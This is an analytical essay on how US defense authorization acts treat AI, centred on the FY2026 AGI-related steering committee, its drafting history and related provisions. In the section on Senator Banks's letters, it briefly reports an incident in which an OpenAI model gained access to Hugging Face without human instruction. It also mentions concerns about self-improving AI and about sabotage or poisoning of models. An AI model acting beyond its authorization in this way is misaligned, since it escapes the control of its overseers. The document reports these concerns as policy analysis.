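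Section 1542 is stronger evidence of a change. It directed the department to develop a "bug bounty" program, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws, for "foundational artificial intelligence models" that it was building into its operations. The section defines these as generative models that are trained on broad, unlabeled data and can be adapted to different tasks with little further training. Researchers usually call these foundation models. A version of that term was therefore in enacted text by December 2023, two years before the FY2026 act, and unlike AGI in section 1535, it was defined.

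Section 1542 also departs from the older idea of AI as a collection of separate applications. If many tools depend on one model, a flaw in the model can affect them all, so it makes sense to test the model itself. But the drafters still aimed to make a product safe enough to use. Their definition depends on how developers train a model and how users adapt it, so it covers small foundation models of little ability as well as the most capable ones.

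### The FY2025 act

For FY2025, most of the AI provisions in both chambers' bills concerned routine uses. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) lists House proposals to teach AI in the Pentagon's high schools, use it in auditing the department's accounts and test it in Marine Corps logistics. Senators wanted to test AI software in depots and shipyards and to make AI systems easier to use.

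Section 225 of the enacted law, which began as section 242 of the Senate committee's bill, gives new duties to the council that Congress had created a year earlier. The council must identify AI models and "advanced artificial intelligence technologies" that could endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, and develop strategies to keep adversaries from obtaining them. ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225* shows that the phrase "advanced artificial intelligence technologies" is in the section's official title, so the negotiators almost certainly noticed it.

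Section 225 treats a model as something like a weapon design, valuable enough for a rival to steal and dangerous in the rival's hands. Earlier acts treated competition with China mainly as a reason for Americans to move faster, while section 225 also treats it as a reason to guard what they had already made. This is much closer to current concerns about frontier models than anything in section 238, although the word "frontier" does not appear in the title or in either summary.

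The word "advanced" also appeared in connection with computing. A bipartisan package of Senate amendments included a section on computing infrastructure "to Enable Advanced AI Capabilities". According to Akin Gump, it directed the Pentagon to plan for the computing power that advanced AI would need in the coming years, and to build AI with general-purpose military applications across language, images, audio and video. The idea was enacted as section 1532, which the National Law Review also describes in terms of advanced AI capabilities. The Pentagon was to build general-purpose AI as well as buy it, but "general-purpose" here refers to a range of military uses and does not imply human abilities.

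The negotiations considerably weakened another part of the Senate package. Senators had proposed requiring the Pentagon to establish a center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons, but DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the final text let the Secretary decide whether to create one. A search for the phrase "AI-enabled weapon systems" would miss this change because the phrase appears in both versions.

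### The AI Security Center and the Senate's dropped AI procedures

The other notable change is in the intelligence division of the FY2025 act. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, had opened an AI Security Center in 2023. Kraus notes that the act gave the center a basis in statute. Because the law now required the center, a future director could not simply close it while that law remained in force.

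The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had wanted the center to do more. Its report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), describes a secure research test bed where people from academia and industry could study the security of AI systems. The version of the section in ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) would also have arranged for qualified researchers to have access to companies' proprietary models. The enacted center has a smaller role, which ETO, the Georgetown University group that runs AGORA, summarizes as countering attacks on AI systems and promoting secure practices. Losing the test bed was a substantive change, because it would have let outsiders examine models that companies normally keep private.

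Section 504 of the same Senate bill came closer still to today's debate about frontier AI. It would have given the President 180 days to issue procedures through which AI companies, their commercial users and independent researchers could warn the government of dangers "emanating from" AI systems. According to Akin Gump's summary, these included biological and chemical risks, foreign influence operations and risks to information security. The government would also have briefed companies about foreign attempts to exploit their systems. The section did not become law.

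The committee's report describes section 504 in a single sentence and gives no reasons for it, so it is little help in judging how worried the senators were. The proposal itself, which asked private companies to report biological risks from their own AI products, is fairly good evidence that by June 2024 the committee had moved some way beyond seeing the government's slow adoption of AI as the main problem.

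### How much had changed before FY2026

By the end of 2024, the defense acts had changed in vocabulary and, more importantly, in subject. In 2018, the drafters mainly worried that the Pentagon would have too little AI. Over the next six years, Congress added provisions about AI-generated content, flaws in widely used models, and models that an adversary might steal. These mostly supplemented the older provisions on adopting AI, which still made up most of the text.

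The vocabulary largely followed the market. "Generative" and "foundational" entered the law in the year after ChatGPT made such systems familiar, and "advanced" came a year later. Akin Gump's account of the FY2025 proposals from both chambers uses neither "frontier" nor "artificial general intelligence". Such a summary would not include every phrase in a bill or committee report, but it would probably have mentioned a provision about preparing for AGI. It seems safe to conclude that neither term was the basis of a major AI provision before FY2026, though bills or committee reports may have used them in passing.

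The terms used in legislation also did not change at the same time as its subjects. Delaney's 2017 bill used the term AGI but was mostly about jobs and competitiveness. Section 225 of the FY2025 act reflects much of the concern that people now have about frontier models, without using the term. A reader who dated the change by when the newer terms first appeared would put Delaney and his colleagues ahead of the senators who wrote section 225, which is probably backwards.

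The main AI sections of these acts contain little about systems more capable than any yet built. Section 238 came closest, requiring a study of "the future of the discipline", but even there Congress asked for near-term recommendations on how to organize the department, whom to recruit and where to invest.

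## The AGI steering committee, from Senate bill to section 1535

Section 1535 of the FY2026 act departs from that pattern. It requires senior Pentagon officials to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. Much of its wording also appears in S. 2604, which Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on July 31, 2025. Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress instead created an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", whose subject is "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities".

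The act still uses the term AGI four times, and it contains much more than Rounds's bill does about keeping AI under human control. The change in the committee's name therefore doesn't by itself show that Congress backed away from AGI.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the U.S. Senate's S. 2604 with the enacted text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The two texts are too alike to be independent. They set the same deadlines and list the same members in the same order. Both also contain the same grammatical error in the list of duties, where the duty about adversaries begins with "assess" instead of "assessing".

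| Subject | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the committee | AGI | Advanced AI capabilities |
| Policy for future systems | No such duty | A "proactive policy" for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI |
| Forecasting | The "current trajectory" of technologies that would support achieving AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that could enable AGI |
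| Adversaries' progress | Their path toward the goal of AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Effects on the military | Applications and implications of AGI | Operational effects of "advanced or general purpose" AI, particularly on future commanders |
| Strategy | Adoption of AGI | Adoption, governance and oversight of "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse |
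| Resources | Includes purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, personnel and infrastructure |
| Threats | Adversaries' use of AGI | Adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No rule | At least once every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |

Every duty in S. 2604 is about AGI, but in the act AGI is central to only one, the forecast of technologies that could enable it. Three other duties mention AGI after the word "including", as one part of a larger subject. This makes AGI less prominent, but the committee still could not properly drop it as speculative, because a policy for advanced systems "including" those that approach AGI has to cover AGI.

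The two remaining duties, on operational effects and on strategy, concern "advanced or general purpose" AI where Rounds had written "artificial general intelligence". The act defines neither "advanced" nor "general purpose". An AI system is usually called general-purpose if it can do many kinds of work, as the language models behind chatbots can, even if it doesn't match a person at any of them. Rounds's bill would have required the Pentagon to have a strategy for adopting AGI. The act's duty is arguably easier to meet, because a strategy for wider and safer use of language models the department already has would be enough, even if it didn't consider AGI.

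By contrast, a policy that dealt only with current chatbots would plainly not satisfy the new first duty. But a system more advanced than anything available in December 2025 may be ordinary by January 2027, and the section leaves open whether officials should measure from the day the act became law or the day they write the policy. The later date seems more sensible, since a policy for systems that already existed would hardly be "proactive".

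The act keeps the Senate bill's list of technologies to watch nearly unchanged. Both texts include "frontier and world models", and neither defines them. (A world model predicts how an environment will change, for instance in response to an action.) Both also list agentic algorithms, which pursue goals over many steps; neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way brain cells work; ideas from cognitive science; and new chip designs. The drafters evidently did not assume that AGI would come from making today's language models larger. The act's entry on infrastructure is longer and refers to the facilities needed to run new systems at the scale officials expect to need.

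For the strategy, Rounds's bill called only for "ethical and policy guardrails". The act adds technical guardrails and specifies that the guardrails should maintain appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse. The committee must also assess whether people will be able to override AI, and how commanders can keep oversight of "mission command", the military practice of giving subordinates a goal and letting them decide how to reach it. An AI system that acts for a commander obviously complicates that practice, and S. 2604 does not mention it.

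The enacted section also dropped the bill's boldest financial idea. Rounds wanted the committee to consider "new or novel funding mechanisms", such as promising to buy a product in advance or guaranteeing a developer's loans, as well as partnerships with private companies. His bill treated AGI largely as something for the Pentagon to acquire, and possibly to help pay for. The enacted section still covers adoption, but it puts far more weight on governance, oversight and risk. Congress used the term AGI less while paying more attention to controlling very capable AI, so use of the term is a poor measure of its concern.

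### A term without a definition

S. 2604 defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", in contrast to narrow AI. The definition is loose, particularly in the word "potential", but it gives officials a starting point. Section 1535 doesn't define AGI, and the 2018 definition of AI that it borrows doesn't help officials decide which systems approach AGI. Its only new definition is of "innovation ecosystem", which matters for choosing some of the committee's members.

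Others have filled the gap with different definitions of AGI. Kraus, writing in Lawfare, describes it as AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thought. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's description of AGI as able to match or exceed people's cognitive abilities "across any task". The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan submitted in June 2026, uses human experts as the benchmark across many domains, including cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement.

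The same system could count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. A model that did most office work well but failed at a few simple puzzles might be an AGI under Kraus's description but would not be one under IBM's. A model that surpassed experts in biology and hacking but could not manage a project might come close to meeting Harrigan's definition but not Kraus's. The choice of definition matters most for the forecast, because a committee that requires success at "any task" will expect AGI later than one that requires success at "most" tasks.

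For now, the committee can choose how to define AGI. It may adopt Rounds's wording, which its members may well know, but the act does not require it to. Harrigan's amendment would order the department to develop its own definitions for several tiers of AGI, which suggests that at least one House member thought the department still needed them six months after the act became law.

The missing definition also limits what readers can infer about Congress from the act. The negotiators may have failed to agree on one, but they may just as well have wanted to leave it to specialists, or not cared.

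### How the provision reached the act

The steering committee provision was probably in the Senate defense bill before Rounds introduced it separately as S. 2604. The Senate committee had filed its version of the defense bill more than two weeks before he introduced his own bill. K&L Gates' *Artificial Intelligence Provisions In The Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a steering committee on the implications of AI as section 1626 of the Senate bill. The firm published the summary on September 15, but the text treats floor debate as still to come, so it almost certainly describes the bill as it left committee.

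If so, S. 2604 is a separate copy of a provision already in the defense bill, or a variant of it. A senator might introduce such a copy, for example, to put his name to an idea or to keep it alive in case the larger bill fails. S. 2604 itself made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee on the day Rounds introduced it, and its status record lists no further action as of late November (U.S. Congress, 2025). Its only cosponsor, the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly, joined on November 20, less than three weeks before the negotiators released their text. The record also lists the Senate's defense bill as related.

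This affects how much support the AGI steering committee appears to have had. S. 2604 had one sponsor for most of the time it was pending and two at the end. But as section 1626, the proposal was part of a bill that nearly the whole Senate committee approved, though in a single vote on all the bill's provisions.

According to ARI, the final section combines content from section 1626 with content from section 235 of the House bill. The table of contents in the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 3838* (2025), the bill as the House committee reported it, jumps from section 230 to section 241, so the House seems to have added section 235 after the bill left committee, probably on the floor in September.

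One possible source of section 235 is an amendment that Representative John Moolenaar submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) in late August. It would have set up a Pentagon initiative to study "highly advanced artificial intelligence". Officials would have reviewed AI companies' safety documents, such as their preparedness frameworks and risk management plans, and talked to leading developers and researchers to anticipate what their systems would be able to do. The subject and timing fit, but this does not prove that the amendment became section 235. If it did, the negotiators left out its most practical part, because section 1535 does not require the committee to consult AI companies or read their documents.

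The change of name is harder to date. Rounds was still using "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on July 31, and the new name was in the compromise text that the negotiators released in December. K&L Gates describes section 1626 as covering "AI intelligence", which may be a garbled version of "artificial general intelligence" but would fit either name. Kraus remarks that an earlier version of the defense bill defined AGI, in terms very close to those of S. 2604. This is better evidence, and it suggests that section 1626 contained Rounds's wording and that the negotiators changed the name and removed the definition during the autumn. It is still possible that the Senate committee had already softened the name in July and that Rounds introduced the stronger version because he preferred it.

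The merger may explain much of the new vocabulary. Negotiators combining a Senate provision on AGI with a House provision on highly advanced AI could easily have arrived at "advanced artificial intelligence, including artificial general intelligence" even if no one objected to the term AGI. A skeptical official or legislator could just as easily have asked for the change. The wording is consistent with both explanations, which have very different implications for how Congress sees AGI.

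The accompanying documents cover different drafts. Any discussion of a steering committee in the Senate committee's report refers to section 1626 as it stood in mid-July. The House committee filed its report before Moolenaar submitted his amendment and before the floor debate, so it cannot cover a section that the House added later. Only the explanatory statement covers the final bill.

### How others describe the section

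Many people who have heard of section 1535 will know it from a headline or a summary. DefenseScoop's headline uses the phrase "steering committee on artificial general intelligence", which is how S. 2604, but not the act, describes the committee. The line below the headline gives the correct name, and the article quotes the first duty in full, so a careful reader would be well informed. But anyone collecting headlines as evidence of how Congress talks about AI would record a phrase that the negotiators had not used.

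ARI goes further in its summary, saying the committee will analyze "AGI development trajectories and timelines" and track AGI progress at home and abroad, and promising that the country "will be prepared for the AGI moment". The act mentions no such moment and refers instead to systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, which suggests gradual development at least as readily as sudden development. ARI also says the Secretary of Defense will lead the committee, but the Secretary only sets it up and is not a member. Since ARI reports that it helped shape both the House and Senate versions, its summary is useful for understanding what one group of advocates hoped the section would do, but it is a poor substitute for the text.

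*NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, from the news site Improve the News, presents arguments for and against the committee. The favorable argument calls it "The Pentagon's AGI Steering Committee", and the critical one dismisses the pursuit of AGI as a dangerous distraction, much as Alexandr Wang had done before a House subcommittee. Both sides are arguing about something closer to Rounds's bill than to the act. Much of the enacted section would be useful even if AGI never arrived, including the work on human override and on how general-purpose AI affects commanders.

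Kraus is more careful and describes officials planning for "advanced AI systems such as artificial general intelligence". This differs slightly from the statute because "such as" makes AGI the typical example, whereas the statute's first duty covers every system beyond the current state of the art and names AGI as the far end of that range.

Some accounts make the opposite error and leave out AGI. AGORA's summary, which a second editor has yet to check, describes policies for adopting AI, the trajectory of AI, its risks and the activities of adversaries, but does not mention AGI. K&L Gates's phrase "AI intelligence" also omits it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* begins with the committee's role in shaping the department's "advanced AI strategy", which is closer to the section's emphasis. A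 researcher who relied on summaries could therefore conclude that section 1535 is mainly about AGI or that it does not mention AGI, depending on which summaries they read.

The stronger accounts all derive from the same few lines of statute, so they should not count as further evidence that Congress has embraced the idea of AGI. They are not exactly wrong, because AGI is in the text. It is also the newest thing there, so a journalist with little space will reasonably choose to mention it.

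### What the Pentagon has to do

Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, co-chair it. The other named members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget; and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The Secretary may add representatives of the military departments, defense innovation centers and other parts of the Pentagon. The section reserves no places for outside scientists, AI companies or civilian agencies.

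The committee must meet at least once every three months, a requirement that S. 2604 lacks. If the Pentagon met the April deadline, the committee must meet at least three times before the report is due and seven times before the section expires.

The Deputy Secretary must send the congressional defense committees a report on the steering committee's findings by January 31, 2027. The report must cover all six duties. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the Deputy Secretary must make the unclassified part public. The section's requirements and authorities end on December 31, 2027.

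The section provides no staff or money, so most of the work will presumably fall to people in the members' offices, who have other jobs. It does not require the Secretary to adopt the policy or strategy that the committee produces, or require the department to test, buy or refrain from buying any AI system. Congress has secured the attention of some very senior officials a few times a year and a document that the public will be able to read.

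The committee's influence is also limited because section 1535 expires eleven months after the report. If the committee forecasts a system that might exist in 2030, no one will have a duty under the section to check the forecast or revise the policy then, unless Congress extends the section or the Pentagon chooses to keep the committee going.

### The April deadline and Senator Banks's letter

On March 3, 2026, four weeks before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth about the committee. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), which first reported the letter, calls the committee "nascent". Banks' office published the full letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked for a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days,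 by May 2, on the department's plans for the committee and its part in competition with China.

The letter shows unusually clearly how one senator sees advanced AI. Banks wrote that many experts expect AI to soon match or surpass people at various tasks, "including AI research and development itself". He did not claim to know how quickly this would happen, and thought the department should prepare for several possibilities. He recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before, and wanted no more such surprises.

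Banks suggested six subjects for the committee:

- how advanced China's frontier AI is, who its most important developers are, and how well the United States can predict their next systems;
- how Chinese scientists and officials think about the future of AI, including "so-called" AGI and superintelligence;
- whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and whether that could give one country a lasting lead;
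- how leading Chinese developers' security practices compare with those of American companies;
- how China might sabotage or poison the development of American frontier models;
- how to detect AI that China develops or uses in secret data centers, for example from power use, cooling or shipments of chips.

Several of Banks's six subjects go well beyond the statute. Section 1535 does not mention AI that improves AI, covert data centers or sabotage, though the duties to forecast technology and analyze adversaries are broad enough to include them. None of the six concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI, human override or the position of commanders, which take up much of the enacted text. His description of the act is also selective. He wrote that the committee must analyze adversaries' trajectories "toward artificial general intelligence", which is closer to S. 2604 than to the act, which covers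 adversaries' use of AI in general and includes AGI as one possibility.

A senator's letter creates no legal duty, and Banks phrased his six subjects as suggestions, but the letter could still influence what the committee does. He pointed out that the committee could set "intelligence requirements", which tell intelligence agencies what the military most needs to know. If an agency began collecting information on Chinese data centers for this reason, that would be a concrete result of section 1535, though outsiders would probably never hear of it.

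Banks wrote before the April 1 deadline, so his letter cannot show whether the Pentagon met it. The section does not require the department to announce the committee, notify Congress of its formation or publish its minutes, so the lack of a public announcement would not be good evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline either. The first thing the department must publish is the report due in January 2027.

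Banks kept writing to the administration about AI, but to other officials. In May he praised five of them, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, for their handling of new threats from advanced AI, including considerations raised by Anthropic's Mythos model (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). In August his office published a letter to Bessent about models that companies had not yet released (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The letter followed reports of several incidents. In one, an OpenAI model gained access to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without human instruction.

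Banks probably addressed these letters to others because they concern the oversight of private companies, for which Hegseth is not the obvious person to ask. The May letter is dated eleven days after the 60-day period for the briefing ended, but the timing need not mean that Hegseth had ignored Banks. The letters suggest that by the summer, Banks's main worries about advanced AI included some that a Pentagon planning committee could do little about.

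### A planning duty or a signal

Basumallik and colleagues warn that Congress sometimes creates committees to send a signal, and there is some reason to think it did so here. The members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon, they have no dedicated staff, and nobody has to follow their advice. By contrast, Axios notes that the Pentagon's budget plan for the same fiscal year allocated $13.4 billion to autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones. A committee doesn't need billions, but a Congress that expected AGI within a few years and took the prospect seriously might have funded some analysts to support it.

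Harrigan's proposal describes a better-equipped version. It would create a permanent group of analysts to follow adversaries' progress toward AGI, give the department special authority to hire experts, and require annual reports on its work, none of which section 1535 does.

The drafting history suggests that Congress wanted to do more than send a signal about AGI. The name was the most valuable part of S. 2604 for that purpose, and Congress dropped it. The final text has a duller title but demands more. It adds a duty to make policy for systems that do not exist, a requirement to forecast over several time horizons, questions about human control, and a minimum number of meetings. Someone who wanted only a gesture had little reason to write a meeting rule. The public report also survived the negotiations, and it could cause the department some embarrassment if the committee has done nothing.

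Congress can easily add duties to a bill, and a long list may lead busy officials to treat each item superficially. Section 1535 is best described as a real planning duty with little support. It is decent evidence that some influential legislators wanted the Pentagon to prepare for AI more advanced than anything available, and that the negotiators were willing to put this into law. But it is weak evidence that Congress as a whole expects AGI or would spend much money on the possibility.

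The January report should help show which of the two readings is right. A report mainly about the safe use of current language models could largely satisfy the duties on operational effects and strategy, where "general purpose" replaced AGI, but not the duties to write a policy for systems more advanced than any existing ones and to forecast which technologies could enable AGI. If the public text omits those parts or covers them only superficially, critics will have reason to call the committee symbolic, though the Pentagon may have put the more interesting forecasts in the classified annex.

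## AI duties in the FY2026 act and briefings requested only in reports

Section 1535 requires officials to study and plan for advanced AI and leaves most other choices to them. Several other AI sections of the FY2026 act give officials less discretion. They require the Pentagon to stop using certain products, change the terms on which it buys AI, and test the models it already has. All these sections have the same legal force, but a ban restricts an official far more than an order to hold meetings. If Congress now saw AI mainly in terms of frontier models and AGI, one might expect those words to appear in the duties that restrict officials most.

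### The ban on DeepSeek and other foreign AI

Section 1532 is the strictest of these sections. According to the Congressional Research Service, it prohibits the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The ban also covers other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary of Defense may waive it case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for military activities that support work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. With a waiver, the department could still analyze a Chinese model to learn what it can do.

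This ban depends on who made a system, so it covers a weak translation program from a Chinese company but not a far more capable American model. Basumallik and colleagues compare it to the FY2019 act, which effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. The strictest AI duty in the FY2026 act therefore takes a form that Congress had already used for telecommunications equipment. The worry behind it, that a supplier may answer to a hostile government, is also much older than any concern about frontier models.

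Under Section 6604, the Director of National Intelligence must write guidelines that require the removal of DeepSeek, or any successor to it, from the intelligence agencies' systems and related ones. This ban is less direct than the Pentagon's because it takes effect only through the Director's guidelines.

The ban also requires someone to decide which companies it covers. In June 2026 Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, proposed that the Secretary of Defense issue department-wide guidance on identifying "covered artificial intelligence companies" and removing their products. The House Armed Services Committee published the proposal in a package of amendments to the FY2027 bill. The proposal suggests that, six months after the act became law, Bacon thought the existing guidance was missing or inadequate, but not that the department was breaking the ban. The Senate Intelligence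 Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a plan to extend section 6604 to products from many other Chinese companies, whether or not they make AI.

### Security rules for contractors

Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to work with industry and universities on a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI. The framework must cover dangers such as disloyal insiders, tampering by adversaries and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. The department must then amend its purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that the practices apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework must also build on existing standards, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program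 for checking how well defense contractors protect sensitive information.

Of the sections considered here, this one probably has the most potential to change how a leading AI company behaves, because a company would have to meet the Pentagon's security standard to win its business. But Congress left the Pentagon to write the standard, and told it to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development. An official who cared mostly about speed could write light rules and still claim to have weighed both.

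Basumallik and colleagues suspect the department will end up here. They point to an AI strategy memo that Secretary Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, three weeks after the act became law. The memo contains the phrase "speed wins" and describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. They think Congress may have to persist to get a serious comparison of costs and benefits.

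Some members of Congress may not want to press very hard. In the same June package, Representative Jeff Crank, a Colorado Republican, offered report language complaining that the certification program imposes "excessive regulatory burdens" and discourages new companies from doing defense work. The department could address Crank's complaint and still comply with section 1513, for example by asking less of small firms. An official who preferred lighter rules for everyone would find some political support in Crank's language, but it can't change what the statute requires.

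### The model assessment team

Section 1533 creates a cross-functional team to work out how the Pentagon should assess AI models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, which also includes the AI and information chiefs of the military departments and combatant commands, and the officials who buy weapons and other equipment. The idea came from the Senate committee, or at least reached the act through it, since *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025) described such a team in the committee's bill in July 2025.

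AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the section's text. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses now, and guidelines for evaluating models it might use later. The framework must include standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements, rules for documenting how developers built a model, and compliance with ethical principles. The department may also rely on other federal agencies' assessments, which could save much duplicated work.

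Section 1533 sets no pass mark for the team's tests, so it would not by itself stop anyone from using a model that did badly on them. Basumallik and colleagues find this partly reasonable because a standard written into a statute can quickly become outdated, but they think Congress should have said more about terms such as "governance structures".

The Secretary must apply the framework to every "major artificial intelligence system", a term that the section does define. A system is major if it meets three conditions:

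- it is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm;
- at least 500 people in the department use it each year;
- it supports military operations, training or planning, or ordinary functions such as personnel management and administration.

The definition excludes systems that the department uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed. None of the three conditions concerns the AI's capabilities. A program that 600 clerks use to process sensitive personnel records could count as major, while a much more capable model that 50 planners use for a secret operation would not. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the department's most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. On the other hand, an auditor can count users fairly easily,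 and there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to the frontier.

The timetable is slow by the standards of the AI industry. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. A dispute over contract terms broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026. In June the President ordered defense and intelligence officials to revise their purchasing procedures within 120 days to allow "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. That period ended in early October, about eight months before the framework is due. The department may well have settled many of its purchasing practices before the team finishes its framework for assessing models.

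### The sandbox task force

Section 1534 creates a task force, also under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to provide "sandboxes" where staff can try out AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) defines a sandbox as a secure, isolated computing environment in which people with varying levels of skill can experiment, train and test without affecting operational systems.

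The sandboxes in this provision are isolated mainly so that beginners can make mistakes safely, although AI safety researchers often use "sandbox" to mean a place to confine a model that might misbehave. The task force must list existing sandboxes, match them to users' needs, write guidance for users at every skill level, and speed up security approvals where possible. Its overall aim is to "accelerate the responsible adoption" of AI, which is very close to the aim of section 238 in 2018.

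### Protecting and sharing intelligence agencies' models

Section 6601 is closer to current worries about frontier AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the head of the National Security Agency to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The guidance is to identify weak points in cybersecurity and in the AI supply chain. Foreign governments have little reason to steal a mediocre model, so the section makes most sense as a response to very capable ones. It continues the work of section 225 of the FY2025 act, which told a Pentagon council to identify models that an adversary might want.

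The binding part of section 6601 is modest because it requires the agency's director to produce guidance, which readers are normally free to ignore. Section 1513 could matter more in practice because the Pentagon can write its security practices into contracts.

Section 6602 encourages the intelligence agencies to share AI with each other. Officials have a year to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little modification, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy that promotes sharing the code and the model weights "to the extent practical". The section also requires model contract terms meant to keep agencies from depending on one company's proprietary technology. Congress directed one official to help protect AI from theft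 and others to share it more freely between agencies. These aims are compatible, but sharing a model creates more copies to protect.

Section 6602 requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to coordinate this search with one other official, the chief AI officer. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* adds that the information officer "shall" also coordinate with Pentagon officials about any system used by the military's own intelligence agencies. Despite the word "shall," this additional coordination is not a legal duty.

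### What officials should have delivered

The act gives dates for most of these duties.

| Due | Duty | Section |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the sandbox task force | 1534 |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | 1533 |
| June 16, 2026 | Update the defense committees on the contractor security rules | 1513 |
| August 1, 2026 | Brief the defense committees on the sandbox task force's goals | 1534 |
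| December 18, 2026 | Identify AI that intelligence agencies could share | 6602 |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose the organizations that will lead on AI applications | 1533 |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework for assessing models | 1533 |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |

Outsiders have little evidence of whether the Pentagon met the first four dates. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July 2026, list the deadlines but do not report that the department met any. They found no public sign of the section 1535 steering committee by June 30, but the department did not have to announce it. Nor did it have to announce the assessment team or the sandbox task force, whose briefings go to congressional committees and need not be public.

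Members of Congress would know whether the deadlines were met, and they sometimes complain in writing, as the intelligence committees did about the missing Ukraine working group. The report language that a House subcommittee drafted in May 2026 contains no complaint about the sandbox task force, which was due in April. This is weak evidence that the April deadline was met, but it isn't evidence about the later deadlines in June and August.

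Section 1533 also requires the Secretary to brief the defense committees within 30 days after completing each of the four steps in the table. If the Secretary never completes a step, the section does not require a briefing on it. The Secretary would still have broken the law by missing the step's deadline, and the committees could still ask why, but they would learn of the problem sooner if the section set a fixed date for each briefing.

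Section 1061 separately requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days whenever it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the policy normally requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before use, but allows a waiver for urgent military needs. Congress has therefore asked to be told about the exceptions, which are probably what it most needs to know. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

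### The President's signing statement

In the signing statement, Trump listed dozens of sections that the administration would read in line with its own view of the President's powers. The list does not include sections 1513, 1532 to 1535, or 6601 to 6604, or the autonomous weapons notice in section 1061.

The statement does name Section 1507, which is in the same part of the act as the Pentagon's AI sections. It bars the Secretary from eliminating certain teams that test the department's cybersecurity unless Congress first receives a certification. Trump wrote that the executive branch reads such provisions as covering only actions for which advance notice is feasible and consistent with the President's powers. The administration was evidently willing to object to a section on a technical subject if it thought the section intruded on the President's authority.

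Its silence on AI is mild evidence that the White House saw no serious conflict in the AI sections. The ban on Chinese AI includes a waiver, and the required briefings mostly concern progress and plans, so there was less to object to. But Trump introduced most of his lists with the word "including", so he could still raise the same objections to other sections later. The silence also does not mean that the White House supported the AI sections or planned to carry them out energetically.

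### Requests that appear only in reports

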